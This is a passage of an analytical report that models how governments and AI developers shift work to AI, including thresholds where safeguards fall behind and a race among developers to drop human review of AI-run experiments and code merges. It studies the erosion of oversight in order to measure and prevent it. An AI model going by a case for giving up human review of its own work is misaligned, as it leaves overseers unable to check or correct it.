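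A lasting rise is different. The critical speed of a long ramp, ε(0.578 − z₀), does not depend on δ. If safeguards in government take ten years to adjust, so that ε is 0.1, the critical speed in the example is about 0.012 per year, one fifth of its earlier value. Slow revision then only postpones the shift. (These figures are illustrations from the shared model.)

A jump in government delegation to AI might come from a single decision rather than from tipping. A minister can order every agency to use AI, or forbid it, and a budget cut can have a similar effect. The change would be abrupt because one decision applied to many agencies, and a later minister could reverse it if enough skilled staff remained. To distinguish this from rate-induced tipping, an analyst would check whether agencies changed on the date of an order or at different times as their backlogs grew.

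Slower recovery from disturbances would be nearly useless as a warning here. If agencies revise their choices every five years, even a healthy system takes years to recover, and an analyst would need decades of data to notice a change. Human reviewers' workload and how often they overturn AI decisions would be better measures. An agency could also periodically test whether it can still do the work without AI.

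### AI developers

AI developers come closest to meeting the conditions for expectation-driven switching. They are few in number, they follow one another closely, they plan for systems that do not exist yet, and they can change how they work within days. Their fundamentals change in large steps, when a new model is ready, rather than in the frequent small steps that the uniqueness theorem requires.

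How much human review to give up is probably the decision that depends most on what rivals do. A developer that lets AI systems run experiments and merge code without review may advance faster, at some risk. If it expects other developers to keep reviewing, it may prefer to do the same. If it expects them to stop, it may stop too for fear of falling behind. Either expectation could be self-fulfilling. This is an inference from developers' incentives, and nobody has estimated how strongly one developer's practices respond to another's.

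The strongest argument against this classification is that Anthropic's figures on code have a simpler explanation. AI became much better at programming between early 2025 and 2026, and engineers can adopt a better tool overnight. On this explanation, developers followed improvements in z so quickly that the change looked sudden from outside. OpenAI's pauses fit this explanation too. The company responded to what it had learned about its own systems, stopped without waiting for others, and resumed when it had better safeguards.

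The pauses offer a rare chance to measure recovery after a known disturbance. Researchers could use OpenAI's records to measure how quickly the share of work done by AI agents returned to its earlier level after the company resumed internal use of its most powerful models on 1 October. If the data are daily and revision is fast, a few weeks might be enough for a rough estimate of κ. The new restrictions complicate the comparison, because agents without internet access may be less useful than before. Even a fast recovery would not rule out an expectation-driven switch.

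It would be more useful to know what share of AI-written code developers merge without human review, and whether their leaders would keep their safeguards if a rival dropped its own. Independent evaluators could also compare what developers believe about one another with what each one does. If every developer underestimated how careful the others were, publishing the comparison might prevent a race that none of them wanted.

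Delegation by developers matters for the other three cases because it may affect how fast z rises. In the safeguard example, society could keep up with a rise of 0.05 a year but not 0.10, so AI systems that doubled the pace of AI research would be enough to tip the share. An analyst who studied only the firms and agencies would find the immediate cause, that safeguards had fallen behind, but would miss the change at the developers that had caused them to do so.
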